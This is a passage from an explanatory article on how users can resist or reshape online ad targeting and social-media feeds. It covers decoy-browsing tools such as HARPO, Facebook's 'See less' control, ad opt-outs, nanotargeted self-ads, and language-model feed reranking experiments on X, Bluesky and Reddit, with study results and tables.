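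Three months later, the researchers visited the same links again, with and without decoy pages. They chose the decoys in three ways: at random from a large web directory, from sites statistically linked to interests the user was unlikely to have, or from sites that had produced such an interest when visited on their own.

| Decoys added to about 100 real pages | Categories gained | Categories lost |
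|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29 | 1.84 |
| 25 at random | 1.90 | 1.45 |
| 25 with a statistical link to unlikely interests | 2.11 | 1.78 |
| 25 that had produced an unlikely interest on their own | 2.29 | 1.65 |
| 50 that had produced an unlikely interest on their own | 2.67 | 1.64 |

In the first row, without any decoys, only 58% of a user's interests overlapped between the two visits, perhaps because much of the browsing was on news sites, whose content and ads change constantly. Compared with that baseline, the best set of 25 decoys added one false category, and doubling the number of decoys added less than half of another.

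The decoys also failed to remove real interests. Profiles lost slightly fewer categories with decoys than without. Degeling and Herrmann suggest that Google was "optimistic" and would assign an interest based on little evidence, sometimes a single site out of a hundred. This makes false interests easy to add, but they do little to hide the real ones.

These results came from an automated browser that stayed on every page for exactly a minute and never clicked anything. Google could easily have recognized it, but the researchers found no sign that Google tried to filter out the decoys.

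### HARPO: learning which decoys work

Most random decoys do little to distort a profile, so *HARPO* (Zhang, Psounis and colleagues, 2021) introduces a browser extension that learns which pages distort it the most. The extension uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher reward.

The researchers could not train it directly on a real ad system, because profiles took about two days to update. They built an imitation first:

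1. They generated 10,000 artificial browsing histories of 20 pages each and had automated browsers visit the pages.
2. They recorded which interests the data broker Oracle assigned to each browser and how much ten advertising bidders offered to show it an ad.
3. They trained models to predict those interests and bids from the text of the pages. The 20 best models for interests correctly predicted about 97% of the cases in which Oracle assigned an interest.
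4. They let HARPO practise on these models. At each step, it looked at the browsing history so far and chose a decoy from 193 categories of shopping pages, such as products for a particular hobby.

HARPO's reward for each decoy was the increase in the profile's error, and the researchers could subtract a penalty for choosing the same page repeatedly:

Reward = increase in error − δ × (number of times HARPO has chosen the page − 1)

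A larger δ produces more varied decoys, which are harder to detect. Once trained, HARPO opens the pages it has chosen in hidden browser tabs at random times. Unlike AdNauseam, it loads each page fully, runs its code, and does not click on ads.

The researchers then tested HARPO on Oracle's real profiles and on real bidders. One page in ten was a decoy. They compared it with simpler methods, including adapted versions of AdNauseam and of Track THIS, a Mozilla tool that opens about 100 preset pages. The AdNauseam version visited random advertising addresses instead of the ads on the user's own pages, so its results are weak evidence of how the real extension performs.

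| Method | Share of listed interests that were false | Average bid, compared with no decoys |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 0% | 1.0 times |
| Adapted AdNauseam | 13% | 1.2 times |
| Adapted Track THIS | 33% | 0.9 times |
| Random shopping pages | 33% | 1.7 times |
| Shopping pages that had earned high rewards on average | 31% | 2.1 times |
| HARPO | 43% | 6.3 times |

An interest counts as "false" here if it did not appear in the profile of an identical browser without decoys. Some of these differences may be drift like that found by Degeling and Herrmann, but the adapted AdNauseam would have been subject to the same drift and reached only 13%.

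HARPO clearly beat the alternatives, although random shopping pages did surprisingly well at adding false interests. Its lead was larger in a test on 100 real browsing histories that AOL had released about 15 years earlier. In that test, 45% of the interests were false with HARPO, compared with 24% with random shopping pages.

Although 43% of the listed interests were false, the other 57% were still true. On average, HARPO added 3.9 false interests to a profile and removed 1.3 real ones. It could work with so few decoys because it adds false interests alongside the real ones instead of diluting them, which would take dozens of decoys per real page. An advertiser looking for campers would still usually find a user who camps, along with some who don't.

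The bids are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues count a higher bid as a gain in privacy because it shows that the bidder has misjudged the user. But the decoys were shopping pages, and advertisers pay more to reach someone who seems about to buy. So a sixfold bid doesn't mean six times as much privacy, and it could bring the user more insistent ads for things they never wanted.

#### Overhead and detection

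HARPO adds little load to the user's computer. When one page in ten was a decoy, it increased processor use on an ordinary laptop by 5.3%, memory use by 3.9% and page load time by 0.2 seconds. When one page in five was a decoy, the share of the user's profile that was false rose by about a third, and processor use rose by 8.8%.

The researchers trained a classifier on browsing histories with and without decoys to test whether a tracker could tell them apart. HARPO was harder to detect than the other methods for the same amount of distortion. The adapted AdNauseam and Track THIS were the easiest to detect, perhaps because a string of advertising addresses or a fixed list of pages looks unusual. All the methods became easier to detect as the share of decoys rose.

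The classifier looked only at page content, but a tracker has other clues. A web page can check whether its tab is visible, so a person who opens dozens of pages in hidden tabs would be easy to notice. Zhang and colleagues say that changes to the browser could hide this, but an ordinary user would need someone else to make them.

They also assume that the tracker starts with no accurate record of the user and doesn't know the user's identity. That rules out an Instagram account with five years of history. HARPO changes only the record of web pages visited. It can't hide how long someone watches a video in an app, or what they buy with a loyalty card.

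HARPO lets users choose which interests to leave alone. In a test with 20 interests, the researchers set it to avoid disturbing five of them, and the average number of changes to those five fell from 0.71 to 0.12. A camper who likes seeing tent ads could keep them. A false interest can be as unwelcome as a true one, so another user could stop the software from suggesting that they have dementia.

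### Decoy likes and ratings

People can also obfuscate the likes and ratings they give a recommender. *Obfuscation as a Privacy Tool* (2019) lists Go Rando, a browser extension that chooses a user's emotional reactions on Facebook at random. Howe and Nissenbaum mention another extension, I Like What I See, which clicks every "Like" link on the page.

Go Rando hides whether a post made someone sad or angry, but not that they reacted to it. Friends also see the random reaction, which could be awkward on a post about a funeral. Neither tool hides how long the user looked at the post, so a feed that relies mainly on watch time would change little.

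Random ratings can hide a user's opinion of one item better than their overall taste. Suppose someone who loves war films tosses a coin before rating each one. On heads, they rate it honestly. On tails, they toss again to choose between thumbs up and thumbs down. They will give a thumbs up to 75% of the war films they like and 25% of any they dislike. A thumbs up for one film is therefore weak evidence that they liked it, and they can plausibly blame the coin.

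The pattern becomes clear as the ratings add up. A user who likes ten war films would give them, on average, about 7.5 thumbs up, compared with 5 from someone who rates at random. That gives a z of 1.6, which could easily be chance. After 40 films, the averages would be 30 and 20, for a z of 3.2. The system can then tell that the user likes war films, even though their opinion of each film is still hidden.

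A user may want their ad profile to be useless, but a recommender that can't detect their interests can't recommend what they like. A viewer who randomizes everything should expect the generalized feed that a new account gets, with more of whatever the decoys happened to favour. For someone who only wants to keep one subject out of their profile, watching videos about it in a signed-out private window does less damage to the rest of the feed.

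### The ethical objections

Obfuscation deceives a company and sometimes costs other people money. Howe and Nissenbaum report that Brunton and Nissenbaum ask designers of obfuscation tools whether their aims are worthy and whether they could achieve them with less harm.

Howe and Nissenbaum respond to the charge of deceit by arguing that disrupting online tracking is morally defensible because the tracking is itself secretive and goes against the wishes of most users. Zhang and colleagues add that people have few other options, because they can't be expected to understand the privacy policies they supposedly agree to. This defense is more persuasive for a tool that misleads only the tracker than for one that also misleads people who have done no tracking.

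Critics also complain that decoys waste bandwidth and computing power. Howe and Nissenbaum call the complaint ironic because advertising already uses so much of both, and they argue that escaping a profile has value. The extra load from HARPO was small, but hiding an interest by dilution would take dozens of decoys per real click, and the load would grow accordingly.

The most serious charge against AdNauseam is click fraud, in which someone generates false clicks to make money from advertisers. Howe and Nissenbaum reply that fraud depends on motive, and that AdNauseam's users don't profit from the clicks. They see the software as acting on the user's behalf and don't think people have a duty to click only on ads that interest them.

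That may answer the accusation of fraud, but the advertiser still has to pay. If the shoe shop from the earlier example pays $2 a click, 50 decoy clicks that get past the filters cost it $100 and bring in no customers. That money can go to the ad network the protest is meant to oppose. Howe and Nissenbaum hope that, with enough users, advertisers would lose trust in the system and push for more privacy-friendly practices. They concede that advertisers might instead get better at filtering out the clicks.

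Websites could lose money too, if advertisers pay less for unreliable profiles or if users hide the ads. Howe and Nissenbaum reject the charge that such users are free riding. They argue that nobody is entitled to track users, and that sites can earn money from ads matched to the page instead of the person. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that ads matched to the page are worth about 52% less. They argue that HARPO does less harm than an ad blocker, because sites can still show ads, and less than AdNauseam, because HARPO doesn't make anyone pay for false clicks.

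People who only want to protect themselves have little reason to choose AdNauseam over an ad blocker such as uBlock Origin. In tests by AdNauseam's own developers, uBlock Origin contacted fewer outside companies and loaded pages faster. It also doesn't make advertisers pay for clicks that no customer made. Decoys make more sense where blocking is impossible, as with a search engine, or where the user wants to protest as well as hide.

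## Changing or buying the ads one sees

Self-targeting means deliberately shaping one's own ad profile or buying ads aimed at oneself. People who edit their profile usually want the company to know something true, such as that they can't bear to see ads for baby clothes this year, whereas decoys are meant to make a profile inaccurate.

### Asking for fewer ads on a topic

Gak, Olojo and Salehi (2022), in *The Distressing Ads That Persist*, interviewed people with histories of disordered eating and found that targeted weight-loss ads made them more anxious about food and exercise. *Recovery in a disordered world*, from the British eating disorder charity Beat, describes a survey of 182 people with experience of eating disorders, 64% of whom felt that harmful ads had targeted them personally. People with bad experiences were probably more likely to answer the survey.

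Facebook lets users mark an ad topic "See less". It promises that they "won't get as many ads about that topic" and that advertisers can't target them based on an interest in it.

The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, tested such controls with Joanna, a young mother who had lost a parent to cancer. According to EDRi's *Algorithms of trauma* (2021), about one in five of the more than 2,000 ads in her feed over two months concerned health, and some showed terminally ill children. Facebook had assigned her 21 health-related interests, including "oncology" and "genetic disorder". After she disabled these interests, ads that used them stopped, but Facebook inferred new interests, such as "Intensive Care Unit" and "Magnetic Resonance Imaging". Ads about parenting decreased at first, then increased again. After two months, she was seeing almost as many disturbing ads as before.

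The study followed only Joanna and did not track a similar user who left the settings alone. Panoptykon Foundation's *Algorithms of trauma 2* (2023) also found that the buttons for hiding unwanted content did not work as promised, but it too followed only one user.

In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) ran a larger test with a comparison group. They recruited 201 Facebook users, assigned each one a topic, either parenting or weight control, and collected 3,868 ads in three rounds about a week apart. In the second round, they asked randomly chosen participants to mark their topic "See less", and 74 did. The table shows the average share of ads on the topic, with loosely related ads counted as half.

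| Group | Before | Straight after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting, marked "See less" | 16.3% | 10.8% | 13.9% |
| Parenting, comparison | 13.0% | 12.3% | 19.1% |
| Weight control, marked "See less" | 3.8% | 6.0% | 11.4% |
| Weight control, comparison | 2.9% | 12.0% | 16.1% |

Neither topic showed a statistically significant effect, even at a lenient 10% level, and Castleman and Korolova call the control ineffective. It clearly didn't eliminate the ads, but "ineffective" may be too strong. Both groups that used the control ended up better off relative to their comparison groups, by 8.5 percentage points for parenting and 5.6 for weight control. Each person supplied only seven or eight ads per round, so one ad could move their share by 12 to 14 points, and a modest benefit would have been hard to detect.

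The "See less" control may also work worst for the people most likely to need it. Among participants who marked parenting "See less", the share of parenting ads rose from 15.5% to 18.3% for women aged 25 to 45, but fell from 18.7% to 4.1% for everyone else. The difference was significant only at the 10% level after a correction for multiple tests, and there was no such gap for weight-control ads.

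### Why removing a label may not stop the ads

In the earlier auction example, the tent maker bid 80 cents a click and its ad had a 4% chance of being clicked, so it beat the shoe shop's ad by 3.2 cents to 2. Suppose the user now marks camping "See less".

If the tent maker targeted people interested in camping, its ad drops out of this user's auctions and the shoe ad wins. But if it targeted only adults in the region, its ad still qualifies. The model can predict a 4% chance from the user's past clicks and visits to camping shops, so the tent ad wins again. In that case, the request would change the outcome only if it also lowered the estimate below 2.5%.

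Many advertisers leave the choice of audience to the platform. *Exploring the Online Micro-targeting Practices of Small, Medium, and Large Businesses* (2022) found that only about 30% of the businesses in its data micro-targeted any ads on Facebook. Meta has since come to treat many of the interests that advertisers select as suggestions, according to Jon Loomer's *Detailed Targeting Is Mostly a Suggestion (And Other Updates)*, and its system can show ads to people outside those interests.

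Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" panel can help a user work out which control to try:

| What the panel lists | What the user can do |
|---|---|
| An interest, such as pizza | Mark the topic "See less" |
| A visit to the advertiser's website, or a customer list | Leave that advertiser's audience |
| Only age, gender, language or country | Nothing that addresses the reason given |

The general explanation in the last row is the most common. A week after participants used "See less", most of the ads they still received on the topic came with only this kind of explanation. The same was true of 67% of ads for local businesses, even though someone had evidently chosen people who lived nearby, or predicted who did. Castleman and Korolova suspect that automated audience selection is responsible but couldn't confirm it because the panel doesn't show whether an advertiser used it.

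### Opting out of personalized ads

A user can also ask ad companies to stop personalizing ads altogether. AdChoices, an American industry programme launched in 2010, offers one web page for opting out of more than 100 companies. A reporter tried it about a decade later for The Markup's *I Tried to Use the Ad Tech Industry’s Tool to Opt Out*.

| Browser | Opt-outs that worked at first, out of 129 | After repeated attempts |
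|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 38 | 126, with cookie protection switched off |
| Chrome | 108 | 125 |

The tool stores each opt-out in a cookie, a small file in the browser. Firefox blocked such cookies by default, so the reporter had to weaken the browser's privacy protection to opt out. Clearing the cookies cancels the opt-outs. The companies promise only not to use data for choosing ads, so they may still collect it. One company required a scan of the reporter's driving licence before it would delete any data.

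The Markup counted only accepted requests, so the trial doesn't show how much the ads changed. *Social media advertising loads as prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what a working opt-out might do. In this field experiment with 1,810 Facebook users, a browser extension replaced targeted ads with untargeted ones for some users, who then clicked on far fewer ads. That would suit someone who wants to buy less. For other users, the extension hid 82% of ads, and their time on Facebook rose by 6%, so people may again spend more time on a feed when it becomes more pleasant.

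### Attracting better ads

Some people try to get ads they would like. In DockYard's *Facebook Experiment* (2014), a woman tired of shopping ads announced a fake tropical holiday and labelled her photos with faraway places. At first she got little more than the occasional luggage discount.

Visiting shops' websites is probably more effective than posting. Castleman and Korolova had trouble finding people who saw weight-control ads, so they asked 79 participants who had seen none to visit sites such as WeightWatchers and Planet Fitness. The share of these ads in the comparison group then rose from 2.9% to 12.0%, and to 16.1% a week later. The study had no group that stayed away from the sites, so a seasonal increase in diet ads could explain part of the rise. But the result fits the HARPO experiments, in which visits to shopping pages changed profiles and bids.

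Someone who would rather see ads for tents than for diets could browse a few camping shops while signed in and with tracking allowed. Arguing with the diet ads is a worse option, because the platform may count a negative comment as interest. EMARKETER's *Meta’s ad targeting may be producing inaccurate results, study suggests* describes a user who left a negative comment on a Harry Potter post and was then listed as interested in Harry Potter.

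### Buying an ad for one person

Anyone with a payment card can advertise, and people have long used this to reach somebody they know. In 2009, the marketer Dave Kerpen used a Facebook ad to tell his wife that he missed her and would soon be home from Texas. He targeted it at married 31-year-old women in New York who worked at his company.

In 2014, Brian Swichkow used ads to take revenge on his roommate, a professional sword swallower who gagged on pills. In the ads, he asked whether it seemed ironic that swallowing swords was easy. Marketing Dive reported that the roommate grew so paranoid that he no longer wanted to talk on the phone. The campaign cost $1.70, according to Business Insider's *This Guy Executed An Epic Revenge Plan On His Roommate* (2014).

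Buying an ad for oneself involves the same steps:

1. Open an advertiser account.
2. Define the audience, either by uploading email addresses or phone numbers or by combining details such as age, town and interests. Users can copy the interests from their own ad settings.
3. Switch off any option that lets the platform go beyond that audience. According to Meta's *Advantage custom audience*, updated in June 2026, expansion of uploaded lists is on by default for the campaign types that support it.
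4. Write the ad, set a budget and an end date, and submit it for review.
5. Open the app and wait for the ad to win an auction.

An advertiser targeting one person can afford to bid high, because that person sees only a limited number of ads a day. But the advertiser can't choose when the ad appears, since the ad still has to beat competing ads.

### How few interests single out one person

González-Cabañas, Cuevas and colleagues (2021), in *Unique on Facebook*, worked out how many interests an advertiser needs to reach one person and then tested the answer on themselves. They used the interest lists of 2,390 people who had installed their browser extension. The median list had 426 interests. For each person, they combined between 1 and 25 interests and used Facebook's advertising tool to check how many users had all of them.

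The number of people who share a set of interests falls quickly as the set grows. The median interest in the data belonged to about 420,000 of 1.5 billion users, or one in 3,600. If interests were unrelated, about 117 people would share two interests of that size, and probably nobody would share three. In practice, it takes more interests to narrow the group that far, because people who like camping also tend to like hiking, and an interest picked at random from somebody's list is usually a popular one.

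Facebook's tool did not report audiences below 20, so the researchers had to extend the trend down to a single person. They fitted this curve:

log(audience size) = B − A × log(number of interests + 1)

A and B are constants estimated from the data. The audience is one person when its logarithm is zero, which happens at 10^(B/A) − 1 interests.

| Chance that the interests fit only one person | Random interests needed | Rarest interests needed |
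|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 17.3 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 22.2 | 4.2 |

In late 2020, researchers ran 21 worldwide ad campaigns aimed at three members of their own team, seven for each person. Each campaign targeted interests picked at random from that person's list and was active for 33 hours.

| Interests used | Campaigns that reached only the author | People reached per campaign | Cost per campaign |
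|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 of 3 | 9,824 to 89,328 | €29 to €30 |
| 7 | 0 of 3 | 1,843 to 2,992 | €29 to €31 |
| 9 | 0 of 3 | 743 to 1,152 | €28 to €29 |
| 12 | 1 of 3 | 1 to 201 | €0.01 to €19 |
| 18 | 2 of 3 | 1 to 92 | €0.01 to €4 |
| 20 | 3 of 3 | 1 | €0 to €0.06 |
| 22 | 3 of 3 | 1 | €0 to €0.01 |

The nine successful campaigns cost €0.12 in total, and Facebook charged nothing for three of them. Almost all the €305 bill came from showing the ads to strangers. Five of the broader campaigns never reached the author, so a narrow audience was cheaper and more reliable for self-targeting. The wait for the first successful ad ranged from 44 minutes to more than 32 hours of campaign time.

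The same approach worked on LinkedIn with the location and skills that people list on their profiles. In *Analysis and Implementation of Nanotargeting on LinkedIn Based on Publicly Available Non-PII*, Merino, González-Cabañas and colleagues (2023) again targeted three authors. All nine campaigns that used 13 or more skills reached only the intended person and cost $0.10 to $0.69 each. The targeted authors saw these ads about once a day, usually as the first ad in the feed.

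That is useful for a prank or a reminder, but also for blackmail. Both teams published their results as warnings about privacy.

### Whether platforms have closed the route

LinkedIn has closed this loophole. It already required campaigns to have an audience of at least 300, but didn't enforce the rule properly until November 2023. It had earlier told Merino and colleagues that their finding was not a vulnerability.

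Meta has made it harder to aim an ad at one person by combining interests. A few days after the 2020 campaigns ended, Facebook closed the researchers' advertising account without explanation. Since then, Meta has combined some narrow interests into broader groups, and older campaigns using the affected interests were due to stop running on January 15, 2026, according to Meta's *Version 24.0* notes. This matters because four interests were enough to single out a person only when they were rare. Where Meta treats interests as suggestions, even 22 of them may no longer limit an ad to one person. Limits on location, age and gender still apply when Meta expands the audience, according to Meta's *Advantage Targeting*. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment under the new rules, so it is unclear whether a combination of interests can still reach one person.

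Uploaded lists have minimum sizes:

| Platform | Smallest usable list |
|---|---|
| Facebook | 100 people |
| X | 100 |
| Google Search, Display and YouTube | 100 active in the past 30 days |
| LinkedIn | 300 |
| TikTok | 1,000 |
| ChatGPT | 25,000 |

The figures for Google and ChatGPT come from Google's *About your data segment compatibility* and OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*. Those for Facebook and LinkedIn come from a software vendor's help page, *What is the minimum audience upload limit?*, updated in March 2026, and those for X and TikTok come from a glossary by Seonio. These third-party figures are less certain. Meta's *Custom Audience* confirms that ads can't run to a list that is too small, but doesn't give the minimum.

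Not all minimum audience sizes are rising. Adegbola reported in *Google lowers audience size limits across Ads* that Google cut its minimum from 1,000 to 100 in 2025. A minimum also doesn't ensure that many people can see the ad. Researchers got past Facebook's earlier limit of 20 by filling the list with accounts that would never see it. González-Cabañas and colleagues therefore recommended a minimum of 1,000 that counts only active users who meet all the targeting conditions. OpenAI applies its much higher limit after exclusions as well.

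A user who follows the rules can still buy an ad that reaches a small group including themselves. Two of the 12-interest campaigns did this by accident, reaching 152 and 201 people, including the targeted author. Each cost about €19 for 33 hours.

### Can a self-bought ad change a habit?

There seems to be no documented case of someone changing their own habits with ads they bought for themselves. The evidence from related cases is anecdotal and not encouraging. A writer for MEL Magazine bought Facebook ads to try to change another person's behaviour. When asked afterwards, the target said he had noticed only an unrelated ad telling him to invest in a cannabis company.

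Larger studies of persuasion offer indirect support at best. González-Cabañas and colleagues cite an experiment with 3.5 million Facebook users in which ads matched to people's psychological traits produced up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than unpersonalized ads. But few people buy anything after seeing an ad, so a 50% increase can still mean that nearly everyone ignores the ad. Buying a product once is also easier than going to bed earlier every night.

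One advantage of a self-bought ad over an alarm is that it appears while the person is scrolling. An ad that reads "You wanted to stop at ten" would work well in a feed if it appeared after ten. But with one view a day at an unpredictable hour, it might just as easily appear in the morning.

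## Replacing the platform's ranking with one's own

Someone who buys an ad to show to themselves still depends on the platform's ranking to deliver it at the right moment. In user-side reranking, software that the user controls reorders or filters the feed after the platform has chosen the items. Instagram, X and YouTube also let people ask in writing for a different feed, but each company decides how much a request counts.

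### How an extension reorders a feed

Most of these tools are browser extensions, small programs that can change a web page before it appears. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, explain how to build one. It works like this:

1. The user opens the feed, and the platform sends the browser a batch of posts.
2. The extension intercepts the batch before the page displays it.
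3. A language model scores each post against the user's aims. For simple aims, a list of keywords will do.
4. The extension sorts the posts by score, and the browser displays them in the new order.
5. When the user scrolls to the end of the batch, the process starts again.

The extension can also move selected posts down by a fixed distance, such as 100 places, or delete them as an ad blocker would.

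Moving a post down the feed can have a large effect on whether people choose it, even if they can still scroll to it. In *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025), 585 people looked at screenshots of Reddit's popular feed and picked posts they wanted to read. The same ten posts appeared in different positions. The odds that someone picked a post were about 40% lower when it was in sixth to tenth place than when it was at the top, although people rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choice.

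Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, give the exact calculation for their extension, which reorders the main feed on X. The user picks from a menu of 78 values, such as "Usefulness" or "Cheerful", and gives each a weight between −1 and 1. The extension silently scrolls through the feed to collect about 70 posts. A language model then rates how strongly each post expresses each chosen value: 0 for not at all, 1 for weakly and 2 for strongly. The score is:

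Score = Σ (user's weight for the value × strength of the value in the post)

This is the same kind of sum that X uses, but the user sets the weights, and predicted likes and replies play no part. In an invented example, a user chooses three values:

| Post | Usefulness (weight 0.8) | Cheerful (weight 0.5) | Spam, reposts, bots (weight −1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to sharpening knives | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
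| Joke about a dog | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Reposted crash compilation | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.0 |

The crash compilation ranks last because it is a repost, not because it shows crashes. An original dashcam clip would avoid the repost penalty, and if the model rated it strongly useful as a warning to drivers, it would tie with the knife guide. The menu describes qualities of posts, so it is a clumsy way to filter out a topic.

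The ratings are also imperfect. In a check on 12 of the values, the model's ratings matched people's 81% of the time on whether a value was present. But people also disagree with each other about this, and the model's ratings were closer to the average human rating than a typical individual rater's were.

### An experiment on hostile political posts

The best evidence that outsiders can change a feed without the platform's help comes from an experiment on X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reported it in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). Most of the details below come from an earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024).

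The researchers wanted to know whether hostile partisan posts make people dislike the other party. Their extension used a language model to check every political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. About one in ten of the posts participants saw beforehand met this standard.

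The 1,256 people who completed the study were Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer. For three days, the extension only observed. For the next seven, it changed the feeds of some participants and left the others alone. There were two separate trials, each with its own comparison group:

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including the comparison group | 727 | 529 |
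| What the extension did | Moved hostile posts far down the feed | Inserted hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds |
| Exposure to hostile posts | 91% lower | 23% higher |
| Warmth towards the other party, out of 100 | 2.1 higher | 2.5 lower |
| Anger while scrolling, out of 100 | 5.1 lower | 5.1 higher |
| Sadness while scrolling, out of 100 | 3.7 lower | 4.4 higher |

A survey the day after the experiment measured the differences in warmth. Piccardi and colleagues compare them to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the opposing party. The differences are still small on a 100-point scale, and uncertain, with a 95% range of 0.2 to 4.1 points in the first trial. The changes in anger and sadness did not show up in the later survey, so they were probably short-lived. Nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasts, as Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment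 shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*.

A placebo effect is unlikely to explain the results. The comparison groups had the same extension and the same delay, and 74% of all participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

For someone who wants a different feed, the 91% reduction matters more than the 2 points. It is about as large as the reductions that sock puppets achieved by pressing "Not interested" every time a topic appeared, but here the participants didn't have to press anything, and X was not involved in the experiment.

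It is unclear whether people also used X less. The earlier version of the paper found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the published version found that people with cleaner feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts.

#### A longer test on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same method with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Participants kept the platform's ranking or got one of five alternatives. Two of these moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of the two also moved down insults and outrage. The other three added or substituted news from credible outlets, posts likely to interest both parties, or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

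On average, the five rankings narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. They had no detectable effect on well-being or on knowledge of the news, even for people whose feeds included extra news.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.04 standard deviations, mostly because of the rankings that added news and challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that the new posts may have displaced material people valued. Ranking insults and outrage lower reduced polarization without significantly worsening the experience, so removing what a person dislikes may be safer than adding content meant to benefit them.

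The alternative rankings barely changed how long people spent on each site. Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by 19 seconds on X. A better ranking probably won't do much to help someone who wants to spend less time on feeds.

None of the participants in either experiment chose their own ranking. The researchers decided what to promote and measured mainly political attitudes, so the results show that reranking can work technically, but not that it gives people the feeds they want.

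### What an extension cannot reach

An extension can only rearrange the posts that the platform sends. If X sends 70 posts and none is about sharpening knives, no set of weights will add one. Because of this limit, Piccardi and colleagues could reduce exposure to hostile posts by moving them down the feed, but had to borrow posts from other participants to increase it. X has also already selected the posts it sends for expected engagement, so reranking for usefulness can only put the most useful of those posts first.

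Extensions also can't normally change what a phone app displays, and people do most of their scrolling on phones. Someone who reranks X on a laptop will usually still see the platform's ranking in the phone app. This limitation kept many people out of the X experiment. On one of the two survey platforms used for recruitment, 4,293 people began the screening task, but only 1,753 installed the extension and opened X, mainly because the others had an unsupported device or browser.

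Scoring posts takes time and computing power. The extension in the X experiment added about three seconds when a user first opened the feed. Alexandria takes five to ten seconds per batch, much of it spent waiting for X to send enough posts. In one of Alexandria's tests, people with the full menu chose about half of the 78 values. Scoring a batch of 70 posts on that many values takes roughly 2,700 ratings, and someone has to pay to run the model that produces them.

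Whoever runs the model can also read the feed. Alexandria sends each post to the researchers' server. Over six months, Stray and colleagues collected 196 million items from participants' feeds, or about 21,000 per person, along with 84 million likes, shares and other actions. The participants had agreed to this, but most of the people who wrote the posts had not. A commercial extension could collect the same data for worse reasons. A model running on the user's own computer would avoid the problem, but none of these three projects relied on one.

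The platform still logs what the user does. This may help the user, because someone who never reaches the crash videos can't watch them and so gives the platform less reason to recommend more.

### What the user has to supply

Once a person can choose the ranking, they have to say what they want. Researchers have tried several ways of asking:

| System | What the user supplies | How the researchers tested it |
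|---|---|---|
| Alexandria | Weights for values on a menu | Interviews with 12 people and an experiment with 257, on X |
| Bonsai | A written purpose for the feed, then edits | Several weeks of use by 15 people on Bluesky |
| Feed elicitation interviews | Answers to a language model's questions | An experiment with 400 people, using Bluesky posts |
| AgentRecommender | A rule about the mix of items, in words | Simulations with data on films, music and household goods |

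#### Choosing from a menu

A menu saves people from thinking of every option themselves. One participant Kolluri and colleagues interviewed noticed "obedient" on the list, thought of videos by "trad wives", and realized they didn't want to see those. Another saw a lot of political posts after the first reranking, worked out which values might be responsible, and changed them.

The researchers built their menu from six published lists of values, including the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs and a list of values for recommender systems. They started with 145 values, removed those that a model can't judge from a single post, such as diversity of content, and merged those that usually occurred together.

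Ten of the 12 interviewees preferred the full menu to one of the six shorter lists, but all of them tried the short list first and so were more practised when they used the full menu. In the larger experiment, people with a short list named a value they missed in 84 answers, and 55 of those had a counterpart on the full menu. Even for the least popular of the 78 values, 32% of the people who could choose it did so. That may show how varied people's wishes are, or only that they had ten minutes to experiment with the sliders.

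#### Writing down a purpose

*Bonsai* (2025) starts with the user's purpose for the feed. Someone might write that they want to keep up with research in their field without reading arguments about universities. A language model turns this into feed rules that the user can inspect and edit.

The 15 participants said that their feeds helped them find relevant posts and avoid overload, and that they felt more in control. But building a feed took more effort than opening an existing one, and some people struggled with it. Participants also expected more of their feeds, because people who have explained exactly what they want are less forgiving when they don't get it.

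#### Answering questions

People often don't know what they have left out of a description until they see the result. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the articulation gap. Someone who asks for funny posts may not have thought about how much sarcasm they can stand, and someone who asks for news may not have considered whether they want opinion pieces. The paper links the gap to the planning fallacy, the tendency to plan for the ideal case, and to the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something well until they have to explain it.

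Their remedy is an interview with a language model, which asks in turn:

1. what the feed is for
2. which topics belong in it
3. which qualities make a post useful or unwelcome, with examples the user may not have considered

A user who requests "practical videos, no accidents" might be asked whether that rules out a film about first aid. The model turns the answers into a longer description, which another step uses to select and rank posts from Bluesky.

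All 400 participants first wrote a description on their own. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to the interview or to a second attempt with similar instructions but no interviewer. Of those who had the interview, 48% preferred the new feed, 23% were neutral and 29% preferred the feed from their first description. Among those who tried again without an interviewer, preferences were almost evenly split. The benefit therefore seems to come from the questions rather than from extra time to think.

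The interview helped most when the first description had left out something specific to the person. Popowski and colleagues found no significant increase in frustration or mental effort. Still, almost three in ten people liked the resulting feed less than the one from their unaided description, so the first version is worth keeping.

#### Looking beyond the supplied list

Sato (2026), in *AgentRecommender*, tackles the problem that a reranker can't show what the platform hasn't sent. The method suits sites that list related items beside each film, song or product. Suppose someone looking at a recent film wants ten recommendations, half of them released before 1990, but the site suggests only recent ones. AgentRecommender proceeds as follows:

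1. It takes the site's ten suggestions as a starting pool.
2. A language model picks the item in the pool most likely to lead to older films.
3. The software opens that item's page in the background and adds the suggestions it finds there to the pool.
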